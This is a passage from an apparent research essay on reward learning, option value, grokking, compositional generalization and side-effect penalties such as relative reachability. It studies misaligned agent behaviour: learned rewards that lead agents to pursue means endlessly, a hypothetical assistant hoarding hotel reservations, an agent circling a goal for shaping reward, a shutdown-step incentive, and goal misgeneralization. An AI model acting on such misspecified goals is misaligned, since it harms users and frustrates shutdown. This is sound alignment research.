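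c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V

for some positive c, some k and some β above 0 and at most 1. The constants c and k only rescale and shift the reward, which doesn't affect which policy is best. The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the system treats a state's whole worth, including its worth as a means, as if it were good in itself.

Marklund and colleagues then show that a standard method, which learns from comparisons rather than demonstrations, produces complete conflation. A person picks the better of two short clips of behaviour, and the system looks for a reward function that explains the picks. The method assumes that the person judges each clip by the total reward within it. They assume instead that people also consider what is likely to follow, as someone comparing two cars considers how well they will age.

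In the shortest case, both clips begin in the same state and last one step, one ending in state x and the other in state y. The shared beginning cancels out, so the person prefers the first clip with probability σ(V(x) − V(y)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference into a probability. The learner assumes that this probability is σ(r̂(x) − r̂(y)), so it fits best when r̂ differs between x and y by exactly as much as V does. If the comparisons link all the states, directly or through others, the learned reward equals V plus a constant with unlimited data. More data can't correct this, because the error is in the learner's assumption about how people choose. With longer clips, the method recovers a mixture of reward and value.

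Marklund and colleagues use a three-state example to show that this can do substantial harm, even though the system earns reward for reaching states that people consider promising. In the common state, the agent earns nothing. If it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and reaches the instrumental state, where it earns −1. From there it can stay, earning −1 at each step, or move to the terminal state, where it earns a large reward M. Every action in the terminal state returns it to the common state.

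Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. The best policy always moves on. On average, it spends 100 steps in the common state for each step in each of the other two, so it earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it pays 1 instead of −1 in the instrumental state. Under this reward, always moving on earns 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there for good and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

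The proxy reward of 1 is more than enough to cause this. With these numbers, anything above about 0.2 in the instrumental state keeps the agent there, and so does a degree of conflation just over 6 per cent. Complete conflation makes the difference extreme:

| State | True reward | Value, relative to the common state |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 18.6 |
| Terminal | 20 | 19.8 |

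An agent that uses the last column as its reward is rewarded almost equally for the means and the end, and it can obtain the means at every step. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, the agent gets stuck pursuing the means if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

The theorem covers only this example, and the paper says its definition of conflation is probably too strict for real learned rewards. But it cites similar behaviour in a 2018 experiment, in which Borja Ibarz and others trained agents on Atari games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, and finishing the level ends the game. The trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In both the theorem's example and the game, the agent can rarely or never revisit a valuable state, but it can repeat a step towards that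 state any number of times.

### Hoarding options

Open options fit that description well. A person can hold an option for a long time but usually uses it only once, which closes it. Marklund and colleagues don't discuss option value, but their example suggests that a system which learned to treat open options as an end would collect and protect them, and never let anyone use them.

Suppose an assistant reserves two hotels, x and y, for a user who doesn't yet know which will suit the trip. With the numbers used earlier for two equally likely ends, the right hotel is worth 10 and the option value of keeping both is 5. That gain comes once, when the user makes a better choice than the assistant could have made today. But an assistant that has learned to treat the 5 as a reward for having both reservations can collect it every day. With a daily discount factor of γ = 0.9, holding both rooms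 forever is worth 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 50, while letting the user pick a hotel is worth only 10. The assistant will therefore keep extending the reservations without ever confirming one, and the user will have nowhere to stay.

An assistant that hoards options can look cautious for quite a while, because for the first few days it does exactly what a good assistant would do. The difference appears once the user has learned enough to choose. Recordings may contain few such moments, because people spend much longer keeping options than using them. A cloned policy is less prone to this failure, because if the recordings include people confirming one hotel and cancelling the other, it will copy that too.

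Marklund and colleagues describe a related problem with shutdown. If the person's end is for the system to switch itself off, steps towards shutdown are means to that end. A system rewarded for each step then has a reason to keep taking such steps without ever shutting down.

### Paying for progress without paying for delay

Designers of reinforcement learning systems met this problem long before AI systems learned rewards from people. A reward that comes only at the goal gives an agent little to learn from, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent from 1998 that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal and earned reward for getting closer. It learned to circle the goal, collecting reward on each approach without arriving.

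A year later, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identified which rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent goes from s to s′. The agent gains when the potential rises and loses when it falls. Over an endless run, all the added terms cancel except −Φ of the starting state, which the agent can't affect, so the best policy stays the same. The paper also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of addition can make a bad policy optimal in some environment.

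This would repair the hotel assistant's reward. If the potential is 5 while both reservations are open and 0 otherwise, opening the choice adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, each further day of holding subtracts 0.5, and closing the choice subtracts 5. The discounted total is zero whether the assistant holds the rooms for one day, ten days or forever. Keeping the option open brings no reward of its own, so the assistant does it only as long as the user's later choice makes it worthwhile.

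However, the same result explains why inverse reinforcement learning can't separate means from ends. Adding a potential leaves behaviour unchanged, so behaviour can't reveal whether a learned reward already contains one. In the formula from Cao and colleagues, the terms with v have the same form as a shaping reward, with −v as the potential. This ambiguity does no harm while the environment stays the same, because every such reward leads to the same actions.

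### The currency that stops buying things

It does harm when the world changes, as in Dai's question to Shah about dollars that no longer buy anything.

Suppose a household owns a sack of rice that is worth 8 to it as food. A buyer offers 100 dollars, which the household can spend the next day on goods worth 10 to it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, selling is worth 9, so people in this position sell, and a system learns from watching them. Different reward functions predict the recorded sales perfectly. One gives 8 for eating the rice, 10 for using the goods and nothing for handling money. Another gives 9 for the act of selling and nothing for what follows.

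Then the currency collapses and 100 dollars buys nothing. A system with the first reward function only needs to learn that shops have stopped taking dollars. Selling the rice now leads to nothing it values, so it keeps the rice. A system with the second may know just as much about the shops, but that doesn't affect its reward, so it continues to sell food for worthless dollars.

Cao and colleagues compare this problem to the Lucas critique in economics. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that a model built from people's past decision rules will fail when policy changes, because people then change their rules. Predicting what they will do instead requires knowing what they were trying to achieve.

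This problem may be even worse for options than for money. People use money every day, so someone would soon notice that a system's valuation of it was out of date, but they may not use an archive or a spare key for years. If the user's archive service announces that it will close in a month and erase its files, an assistant with a learned reward for archiving will keep sending footage there, and perhaps nobody will notice until the festival asks for the longer cut.

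### Learning rewards that survive a change

Fu and colleagues tried to remove this dependence by requiring the learned reward to depend only on the current state, since a shaping term depends on where an action leads. Their method puts the potential in a separate part of the model, which users can discard after training. If the true reward also depends only on the state, and the environment meets a condition on how its states connect, the method can recover that reward up to a constant, as it did in a test with 16 states. When the team let the learned reward depend on actions too, the method recovered a shaped reward. After the team changed how actions led from state to state, an agent trained on that shaped reward did only slightly better than one acting at random.

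Their maze experiment comes close to what AI researchers call goal misgeneralization, in which a system remains capable in a new situation but pursues a goal that only happened to match the intended one during training. A simulated point had to reach a target in a small maze where a wall forced it to go round on the left. For the test, the team moved the wall so that the point had to go round on the right. Agents then trained in the new maze on rewards learned from the old one. When the learned reward could depend on actions as well as states, the agents headed for the old route, which was now blocked. Only agents with a state-only reward consistently reached the target. The expert had gone left to reach the target, and the methods without the state-only restriction had learned to reward going left. The match isn't exact, because goal misgeneralization usually refers to a trained policy that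 carries the wrong goal into a new situation, whereas here the wrong goal was in the learned reward.

Restricting the reward to states leaves out ends that concern actions. For example, a user may mind the assistant reading private letters even if every file ends up where it should. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, call the state-only assumption strict. Their method lets the reward depend on actions, but first converts states and actions into a representation trained to contain as little information as possible about how the environment works.

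Restricting the reward to depend only on the state does not prevent a learner from conflating means with ends either, because the value function also depends only on the state. The comparison method of Marklund and colleagues recovers that value function. "Both reservations are open" describes a state, so a learner that overlooks planning can reward it while obeying the restriction. The method of Fu and colleagues can do better because it models the expert as someone who plans ahead.

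### What varied demonstrations add

A good reply is that people act in more than one environment. If an assistant sees the same person in many circumstances, a reward function has to fit the person's behavior in all of them, and most wrong reward functions will fail to fit it in at least one.

The three people with old footage behaved identically, but one change in their environment is enough to distinguish them. Suppose each learns that a fault wipes the archive every night. Archiving and deleting now lead to the same result, so only the immediate reward matters. The person who likes archiving still archives nine times in ten. The one who archived only in case they needed the footage has no reason to prefer either action and archives half the time. The one who hates the work archives about one time in ten.

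Cao and colleagues proved this in general. An observer who knows a person's policy in two sufficiently different environments with the same reward can determine that reward up to a constant. Knowing the policy under two different discount rates can also be enough, because the discount rate changes how much the future counts but not the immediate rewards. Dai's worry about a learner that can't tell means from ends therefore doesn't apply to every learner. Demonstrations can reveal ends if they show what people do when a means stops working.

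But "differ enough" is a demanding condition when the number of recordings is limited. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, one good and one neutral. In the first environment, chance alone decides the next state, so the person's actions are random. In the second, the actions make only a tiny difference. Together, the two environments satisfy the formal condition for identifying the reward exactly. Yet the reverse of the true reward, which makes the good state bad, fits the person's behavior perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second. In a third environment, where actions matter a lot, an agent with the reversed reward prefers to leave the good state.

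Something similar would happen if all the recordings came from people with enormous disks. They have room to keep everything, so an observer learns almost nothing about what they would save if they had to choose. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different two environments are. They prove that what is learned from recordings in two sufficiently different environments can transfer to any other, while what is learned from one environment transfers only to slightly changed versions of it.

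Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) test variety most directly in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They generated random environments with 20 states and five actions, gave each method 100 demonstrations and tested it on 1,000 new environments. Some methods learned from a single environment, and others could draw on a training set of ten. In the "evenly varied" sets, a reward learned in any one environment transferred poorly to the others. In the "unevenly varied" sets, only some of the environments resembled each other. The figures give each method's shortfall from the best possible return in its worst test environment, multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

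| Method | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Copying, many environments | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Reward learning, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Reward learning, each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward learning, system picks the environments | 2.9 | 12.6 |

With a single environment, copying beat reward learning in both columns. So inferring a reward is not an advantage in itself, and a planner pursuing a partly wrong reward can do worse than a plain copy. In the evenly varied sets, most of the improvement came from variety. Copying also improved with variety, though the two copying methods use different algorithms and so aren't strictly comparable. In the unevenly varied sets, taking the environments in turn barely beat copying from one of them. The clear gain came from letting the system choose where to watch the expert next,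 based on what it still didn't know about the reward.

In a second experiment, with sets of 100 small mazes, the system often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. These mazes are useful because an expert who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows the system that the expert doesn't care about the other squares for their own sake. The squares on the way to a goal were only means to reach it. The collapse of the currency shows in the same way that dollars were only a means.

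Villin and colleagues also prove that the error in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but had no effect on behaviour in any of the training environments, so more demonstrations in those environments can't reduce it. Their experiments and guarantees cover only environments small enough for the system to list in full, with an expert who acts nearly optimally for a reward that stays the same. Real users forget things, change their minds and act on incomplete information. Someone who keeps archiving to a service without knowing it has failed looks just like someone who enjoys archiving.

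A small file might hold the only key to an encrypted backup. Comparing people who still have their backup with people who know theirs is gone would help show whether the key is a means or an end. If the first group keeps the key and the second deletes it, the key was a means. Ordinary recordings will rarely include that contrast, since few people lose a backup while someone is recording them. A designer could stage it, but would first have to suspect what the file was for. The system that Villin and colleagues built can choose among environments, but only from a list that people supply.

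## When neural networks learn a rule rather than memorize its examples

Researchers have trained neural networks on real multiplication tables and similar ones, so part of Wei Dai's comparison between option value and a multiplication table can be tested directly. If a network can only store the entries it has seen, an assistant trained on recordings will have no basis for handling a file unlike any in them. But if a network can learn the rule behind the entries, the assistant could handle such a file as long as the recordings contain all the information the rule depends on.

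### Filling in half a table

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, gave a network almost exactly the task that Dai describes. Their table covered division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 uses only the numbers 0 to 96 and replaces any larger result with its remainder after division by 97. For example, 3 divided by 2 is 50, because 2 × 50 is 100, which leaves a remainder of 3. The network was a small transformer, the type of network that underlies today's language models, and it trained on a random half of the table's 9,312 entries. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had only the entries to learn from, with no indication that 50 follows 49 or that the symbols were numbers.

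Within 1,000 training steps, the network gave the right answer for nearly every entry in the half of the table it was trained on. It had memorized them, since it did no better than chance on the other half. It showed very little improvement there until 100,000 steps, but by about 1,000,000 it could fill in the missing half almost perfectly. Power and colleagues call this late jump "grokking".

Training continues to adjust a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, even after the network answers every training question correctly. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) explain in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* that this happens because a correct answer can still carry less than full confidence. Many settings of the weights fit the training half of the table, and some of those also fit the rest. Training first reaches a setting that fits only the training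 half, and later adjustments can move the network to one that fits the whole table.

A network that starts by memorizing examples can later learn the rule, but it doesn't always. Power and colleagues also trained a network on the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, but within 100,000 steps it learned nothing beyond its examples, even when those made up 95 per cent of the table. Yet the same kind of network did learn an operation that looks more complicated, which divides when the second number is odd and subtracts when it is even. Since a network can fail to learn a rule that is short to write down, the short formula for option value doesn't show that a network could learn it.

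The choice of examples can matter as much as their number. Tian and colleagues used addition modulo 97, where a + b equals b + a, and again trained a network on half the table. The network grokked when that half was chosen at random. They then changed only the split, so that pairs such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 always fell on the same side. In ten runs with different splits of this kind, the network never learned the other half. The training half was the same size but held less information, because a random half includes about three quarters of the sums in at least one order, while the paired half includes only half of them, nearly all in both orders.

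Recordings of people tidying could easily have the same fault. A thousand recordings of people keeping their tax receipts would teach a model little more than the first hundred, while one of someone throwing out a key after losing the backup it unlocked may teach it a lot.

Whether memorization comes first also depends on the size of the network. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how long networks of various sizes took to learn a division table, and how long they took to memorize the same quantity of random answers. Small networks learned the rule faster than they could memorize, so they learned it without memorizing the table first. Larger ones were faster at memorizing, so they memorized first and grokked later. Bigger tables take longer to memorize, and for division modulo 197 and 199, no network size they tried led to memorization first in all ten runs.

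The two kinds of learning also overlap. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026), a network had to fill in a 6-by-6 grid according to a fixed rule and then add four random bits that differed for each example and could only be memorized. With a large training set, it got whole grids right before it had memorized the bits. The rule was easier to learn than the four bits because every example helped teach the rule, while only one example helped with each set of bits.

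Learning a rule has an advantage over memorizing when there are too many cases to memorize quickly. Recordings of people tidying may not include enough cases. A thousand decisions to keep or discard a file contain at most 1,000 bits of information. Song and Ye measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter in their networks. At that rate, fewer than 1,300 parameters could store all the decisions, and language models have billions.

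### Multiplying from answers alone

The full table for division modulo 97 is small enough to list, but there are about 81 million ways to multiply two four-digit numbers, so a network has to learn the procedure from a tiny sample. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 examples that gave only the two numbers and their product. It got less than 1 per cent of new products right, as did a larger twelve-layer network. The two-layer network hadn't memorized its examples either, because it got only about 1 per cent of those right. It therefore fits neither case in Dai's comparison, which is between a learner that has the rule and one that has the entries.

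To see what it was missing, take 12 × 34 and work from the right. The units digit comes from 2 × 4 = 8. The tens digit needs two products, 2 × 3 and 1 × 4, which add up to 10, so the digit is 0 and 1 carries over. The hundreds digit is 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, or 4, and the answer is 408. Products of single digits such as 2 × 3 are called partial products. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right and starting at 0, then digit k of the answer depends on a running sum:

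ĉₖ = (the sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + the carry from digit k − 1

The digit is the remainder when ĉₖ is divided by 10, and the next carry is ĉₖ/10 rounded down. With four-digit numbers, a middle digit can depend on four partial products of its own and, through the carry, on all the partial products to its right.

The network trained only on answers quickly learned the first digit and the last two, and later learned one more. It never learned the four in between. It still got about 81 per cent of individual digits right, but it almost never produced a correct product.

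Bai and colleagues then trained the same small network on examples that included the intermediate steps, so that the example for 12 × 34 contained 48 + 360 and the running total 408 before the answer. After each pass through the data, they deleted a few more of the steps, starting from the left, until only the question and the answer remained. This network got every test product right without writing out any steps. The team found that its first layer computed and stored partial products, and its second layer collected the ones needed for each digit of the answer.

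The team therefore tried a simpler remedy. They trained another network on questions and answers only, without the written working, but added an auxiliary loss, a second penalty alongside the usual one for wrong answers. It penalized the network whenever a simple read-out from its second layer failed to match the running sum ĉₖ. This network reached 99 per cent accuracy.

| What the training included | Layers | Four-digit products right |
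|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 2 | under 1% |
| Answers only | 12 | under 1% |
| Working, gradually withdrawn | 2 | 100% |
| Answers, plus a penalty on the running sum | 2 | 99% |

Training on answers alone sometimes works. Bai and colleagues mention a model with two billion parameters that another team had trained to 95 per cent accuracy, and So and colleagues found that six-layer networks can learn to multiply three-digit numbers without any working. A language model that can write out its steps or use a calculator doesn't need to find the product in one go. But for a given network, adding the intermediate quantities to the training took it from getting almost no products right to getting almost all of them right, while adding ten layers made no difference.

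Recordings of people tidying mostly show a folder and what happened to it. They leave out what the footage could be used for, who might ask for it and how bad it would be not to have it. This is an argument for training models on the reasons for decisions as well as the decisions. Training on reasons is harder here than it was for Bai and colleagues, who knew the correct running sum for every example, because nobody has a correct figure for how much a stranger might one day want an old film.

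### A rule that works at any length

A network can also handle every case of a familiar size but fail on larger ones. Zichao Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that multiplication looks hard for networks mainly because of how people present it. Wei wrote the two numbers in binary and laid them out as a grid, with each cell holding the product of one bit from each number. The values then slide diagonally into a single column, where carries pass from one cell to the next. Every step involves only neighbouring cells, so the process can run on a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by the same local rule.

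Wei's automaton, which has just 321 parameters, learned that local rule from numbers of two to six bits. It then correctly multiplied every pair it was tested on, up to numbers of 4,096 bits. Five other networks, including transformers, received the same grid and training. All five learned to predict single steps perfectly, but their accuracy fell to zero on longer numbers. Wei attributes this to updates that the networks couldn't repeat reliably. The transformers, for instance, had learned patterns that held only for grids of the size they trained on.

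The automaton's success owes a lot to its designer. The starting grid contains all the partial products. Each cell also receives a signal for whether its value is odd or even, which is most of what carrying in binary requires, and a rounding step removes small errors before they accumulate. Wei also supplied the correct next step for every training example. The network had to learn how values move and carry, in a layout that made this easy.

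The failures are more instructive for someone choosing an assistant, because all six networks scored perfectly on the training data, and those results did not show which network's rule would last. Tidying a disk also involves repeated steps that depend on earlier ones. Deleting one copy of a file is harmless while another copy exists, but an assistant that judges each deletion correctly in isolation can still delete both.

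### New combinations of familiar parts

To recognize that a two-kilobyte file is worth keeping, an assistant must combine the facts that the file is a key, that the backup is locked, and that people want to get their things back. It may have learned each fact separately. Researchers call the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts compositional generalization, and they disagree about how much of it neural networks have.

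Part of the disagreement comes from tests that are easier than they look. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers to apply chains of simple operations to strings of letters, such as sorting them, keeping only the vowels or returning the most common letter. Some networks saw only the final output during training, and others saw the result of each step. When tested on chains that hadn't occurred in training, the networks that had seen only final outputs scored almost perfectly on some tests and zero on others.

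This is because different chains can have the same effect. For example, if the most common letter in a word is a vowel, you can keep only the vowels and then take the most common letter, or do the steps in reverse, and get the same result. So a chain that wasn't in the training set may have the same effect as one that was. The networks trained on final outputs got 70 per cent right when every test chain had an equivalent in the training set, and 4 per cent when none did.

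Networks that trained on the intermediate results did much better on new chains, and were nearly perfect even when every chain had a different overall effect. But they also did worse when operations appeared in positions and pairs that were rare in training. A larger language model, Llama3-8B, showed the first effect on real code. It got substantially better at predicting a program's output after training on other programs that did the same job, but only slightly better when the job was new.

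An evaluator testing whether an assistant has learned to keep options open could make the same mistake. Suppose the recordings show people archiving raw film footage, and the test uses raw podcast audio. The test changes the file type but not the reason for keeping the file. The key to the encrypted backup is a better test, as long as nothing in the recordings was worth keeping for the access it gave to something else.

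Memorization can help with new combinations too. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, studied data in which most features are rare. They proved that a linear model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, can learn the contributions of many features it saw only once. It then does well on examples that combine several of these features, even if no training example did. The expected squared error on an example with t of these features is at most about σ²t, where σ² measures the noise in the training answers.

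In their experiments, neural networks learned to predict the sum of three handwritten digits from images. A network that processed each image separately and then combined the results did well on unfamiliar sets, while one that processed all three as a single picture did significantly worse. The team also added unusual characters that each appeared exactly once. Networks that had memorized these characters could handle test examples containing two of them. Networks trained with strong weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights towards zero, had not memorized them and did much worse. Power and colleagues had found that weight decay helps networks to grok, more than halving the number of examples needed compared with most other adjustments they tried. A setting that helps a network find a rule can thus keep it from memorizing the rare facts it needs to apply that rule. For example, an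 assistant may see only once which file opens the backup, and if it doesn't retain that fact, a general understanding of keys won't supply it.

In 2023, the cognitive scientists Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network on many small invented languages so that it would learn how to pick up a new one. In each episode, hidden rules turned strings of made-up words into strings of colours, and the network had to translate new strings after seeing a few examples. This method would suit an assistant well, since it could train on many users and learn to work out a new user's wants from a few of their choices. Lake and Baroni presented their result, which is disputed, as an answer to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued in 1988 that neural networks, unlike people, cannot be relied on to recombine what they know systematically.

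Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, dispute this. They found that 179 of the 200 validation episodes used a combination of rules that had already occurred in training, ignoring which word or colour stood for what. They also ran the trained network ten times on each test question. In its worst episode it succeeded only 41 per cent of the time, largely because it confused a word meaning "twice", which appeared in only one example, with a word meaning "three times".

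The overlap is the more serious criticism, since it leaves few episodes that test new combinations. The 41 per cent is the lowest score among the test episodes, so we can infer little from it about the typical score. Woydt and colleagues conclude that neural networks in general still lack systematic compositional abilities, but the failings of one small network are weak evidence for so broad a claim. For the assistant, the criticism about overlap means that new users in a test should differ in how their wants fit together, not only in the names of their files.

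### From multiplication to option value

These experiments answer one part of Dai's worry by showing that networks can learn more than brute facts, though they may need well-chosen examples or intermediate steps to do so. The result carries over to option value only if option value is the kind of rule that networks can learn and the demonstrations contain the rule's inputs.

There is little reason to doubt that a neural network can learn the formula for option value, which uses only maximums and averages. These are simple compared with division modulo 97, which networks have learned. The formula also requires a set of possible ends with their probabilities and, because people want outcomes rather than files, a model of what leads to those outcomes. Demonstrations provide much more information about some of these than about others.

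Recordings are most informative about the effects of actions, because each one shows a situation, an action and the situation that followed. In *Internalized Experience*, Long, Xinnan Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on such records from simulated worlds. The model predicted the next state exactly in 98.7 per cent of cases when the training data contained five types of action, but in only 47.7 per cent on the same questions when it contained twenty. Using records from 1,600 starting situations instead of 50, with no more training steps, raised the model's accuracy at recognizing which actions were possible from 39 to about 62 per cent. In real recordings, however, the consequences of irreversible mistakes are among the least recorded, although an assistant needs them most, because people rarely do things like delete their only key to see what happens.

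The ends are a harder problem. A recording shows the file and the decision but not the end that connected them, so it is more like a multiplication table with one factor covered. A learner that sees 7 paired with 42, 8 with 48 and 9 with 54 will correctly conclude that the rule is to multiply by six. That rule works for numbers the learner has never seen, but it gives wrong answers once the covered factor changes to three. If the covered factor varies from entry to entry, the learner sees 7 paired with 42 in one place and with 21 in another, and can do no better than a compromise between the two.

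Compromise is particularly bad for option value, because the people in the recordings usually know more about their own ends than the assistant does. Suppose ten people have old film footage on a full disk. Nine of them know they will never recut their film, so they delete the footage. The tenth may want to recut, so he archives his. All ten act sensibly, but an assistant that copies them will delete a new user's footage nine times in ten, or every time if it picks the most common choice.

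But the assistant doesn't know which of its ten teachers the user resembles. In the earlier example, a one in ten chance that the user would want to recut the film was enough to make archiving the better choice, provided the assistant didn't discount the future too steeply. So it should archive the footage, even though nine of the ten teachers were right to delete theirs. More recordings of the same kind would only make it more confident in deleting.

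Better examples would come from people who look after other people's belongings, such as archivists, personal assistants or relatives clearing a house. They face the same uncertainty as the assistant, so their choices average over the possible ends, while owners' choices do not. A network still might not learn the general rule from these examples, because they wouldn't show which possible ends the person had in mind.

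The maximum appears only when someone comes back and chooses from what was kept, which is rare, as with the hotel reservations. Even then, the recording contains one choice and its result, but no information about how well the other items would have served.

A language model has an advantage over the learner in Dai's comparison because it doesn't start from the recordings. Its training text is full of people explaining what they kept, what they threw away and what they later regretted, which reveals much about the ends they had in mind. The model is therefore no longer the kind of system Dai objected to, one without any idea of ends.

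Arithmetic differs from this case in other ways, and the differences don't all support the same conclusion. Multiplication has one exact rule, and a training example shows immediately whether an answer is right. Nobody can grade a decision about the footage that quickly, because the festival may call in the spring, in six years, or never. If nobody regrets a reckless deletion, it looks the same as a wise one.

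On the other hand, a single wrong digit makes a product wrong, whereas an assistant only has to rank the files sensibly, and a rough estimate of their value will often be enough. An assistant that handled 81 per cent of files well might be worth having, even though the network that got 81 per cent of digits right was useless for multiplication. But the network's errors were all in the digits that depended on the most information. If an assistant's errors follow the same pattern, it will handle receipts and installer files well and the key badly.

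### How close experiments have come

No experiment appears to have directly tested whether a network can learn from demonstrations to preserve option value in new cases. The closest positive evidence is about a related habit, gathering information before acting. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to imitate an expert in a system of five variables, A to E, whose influences on one another changed in every episode. The expert first altered each variable in turn to see what it affected. A cue then indicated which variable to maximize, and the expert made the change that would increase it most.

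In the training data, D never influenced E, even indirectly. The team then put the network into systems where E depended mainly on D. The network ran its own experiments, found the new link and used it to earn close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched any of four simpler strategies the team considered. In a version with ten variables, where a cue marked five as relevant, the network also experimented on exactly those five when it had never seen that set before.

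Imitation can therefore teach a general policy of learning before choosing, which is half of what makes option value useful. But the cue specified the network's goal, so its ends were never uncertain. The experiments also used up no options, because altering one variable never ruled out altering another. A network that had to use up options to learn about them would face a different problem.

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, studied a situation closer to the assistant's. Their language-model agents could ask the user a question, search for information, take a reversible action or commit to an irreversible one. Records of past runs show only the outcome of the action the agent took, so the team copied the simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and tried every available type of action from each, which produced 3,115 outcomes. They then trained a separate controller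 to predict each action's outcome and choose the best action.

The controller improved a small agent's overall score by up to 0.0575. But the team had decided in advance how to score outcomes, with credit for completing the task and fixed penalties for interaction and for unauthorized irreversible actions. The controller learned which actions serve a known end, without having to infer that end or allow for several. Its training also went well beyond demonstrations. In a simulator, one can delete the footage, see what happens and start again, but the owner of the only copy can't.

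Even a network that has learned all the parts may not use them. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that moved around grid worlds described in text. The models often held more reliable information about the state of the world and the value of each action than their behaviour suggested. So even if an assistant represents what its user may want, it may not keep the right files.

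A direct test would have to hide the ends from the learner and vary them. For example, demonstrators could look after a store of items for clients who reveal what they want only later, and the learner would see what the demonstrators kept and what the clients took. Some test items should be useful in ways that no training item was, so that the learner can't succeed just by matching them to familiar cases. The experimenters could then announce that clients no longer want a certain kind of thing and see whether the learner, without new demonstrations, discards the items that were useful only for meeting that demand.

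## Penalties for lost reachability and attainable utility

A designer who doesn't want to depend on demonstrations can write a preference for keeping options open directly into an agent's reward. Most of the work on this comes from research on side effects, the damage an agent does while pursuing its goal because its reward doesn't account for that damage. If an agent has to carry a box across a room and the shortest path runs through a vase, a reward for delivering the box gives it no reason to walk around the vase. Nobody can list in advance everything an agent might damage, so researchers have looked for a general penalty that protects things like the vase without a separate rule for each.

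*Low impact*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes the hope behind these penalties. A list of bad effects to avoid has no simple core, because "bad" depends on what people value, but "have fewer side effects" may have one that an AI could learn with a manageable amount of training. Wei Dai compares the list to a memorized multiplication table and the penalty to the rule for multiplying. Three designs show how well such a rule can work when the system doesn't know the ends it serves.

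### Relative reachability

In the design of Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives at each step

r(s,a) − β d(s′; b)

Here r is the reward for the task, s′ is the state that the action leads to, and b is the baseline state, which represents what would have happened otherwise. The function d measures how far s′ deviates from b, and β sets the weight given to that deviation.

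The team defines the reachability of a state y from a state x as R(x;y) = max E[γᴺ], where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y and the maximum runs over policies. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. The simplest penalty would be 1 − R(s′;b), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But any irreversible action brings that penalty to its maximum, so an agent that has to break one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the losses over all states:

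d(s′; b) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(b;s) − R(s′;s), 0)

where |S| is the number of states. States that become easier to reach don't reduce the penalty.

Suppose the film footage can be on the disk, in the archive, or deleted. Each change takes one step, γ is 0.9, and deleted footage cannot be recovered. The baseline is to leave the footage on the disk.

| State to reach | If the assistant does nothing | After archiving | After deleting |
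|---|---|---|---|
| On the disk | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| In the archive | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Deleted | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Average loss | 0 | 0.03 | 0.63 |

In the earlier example, deleting the footage brought one more unit of reward by morning than archiving it. The penalty for deleting is larger by 0.6β, so the assistant archives the footage whenever β is above about 1.7, even though it knows nothing about film festivals. But the same table also describes an installer file that nobody will ever run again, so the assistant receives the same 0.63β penalty for deleting that file.

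Krakovna and colleagues tested the measure in gridworlds, small simulated worlds in which an agent moves between squares. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take a short path, pushing the box into a corner for good, or a slightly longer path that leaves the box movable. Neither path lets the agent restore the starting position exactly, so the simple penalty is the same for both, and the agent took the short one. With relative reachability, it took the longer path almost every time.

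### Attainable utility preservation

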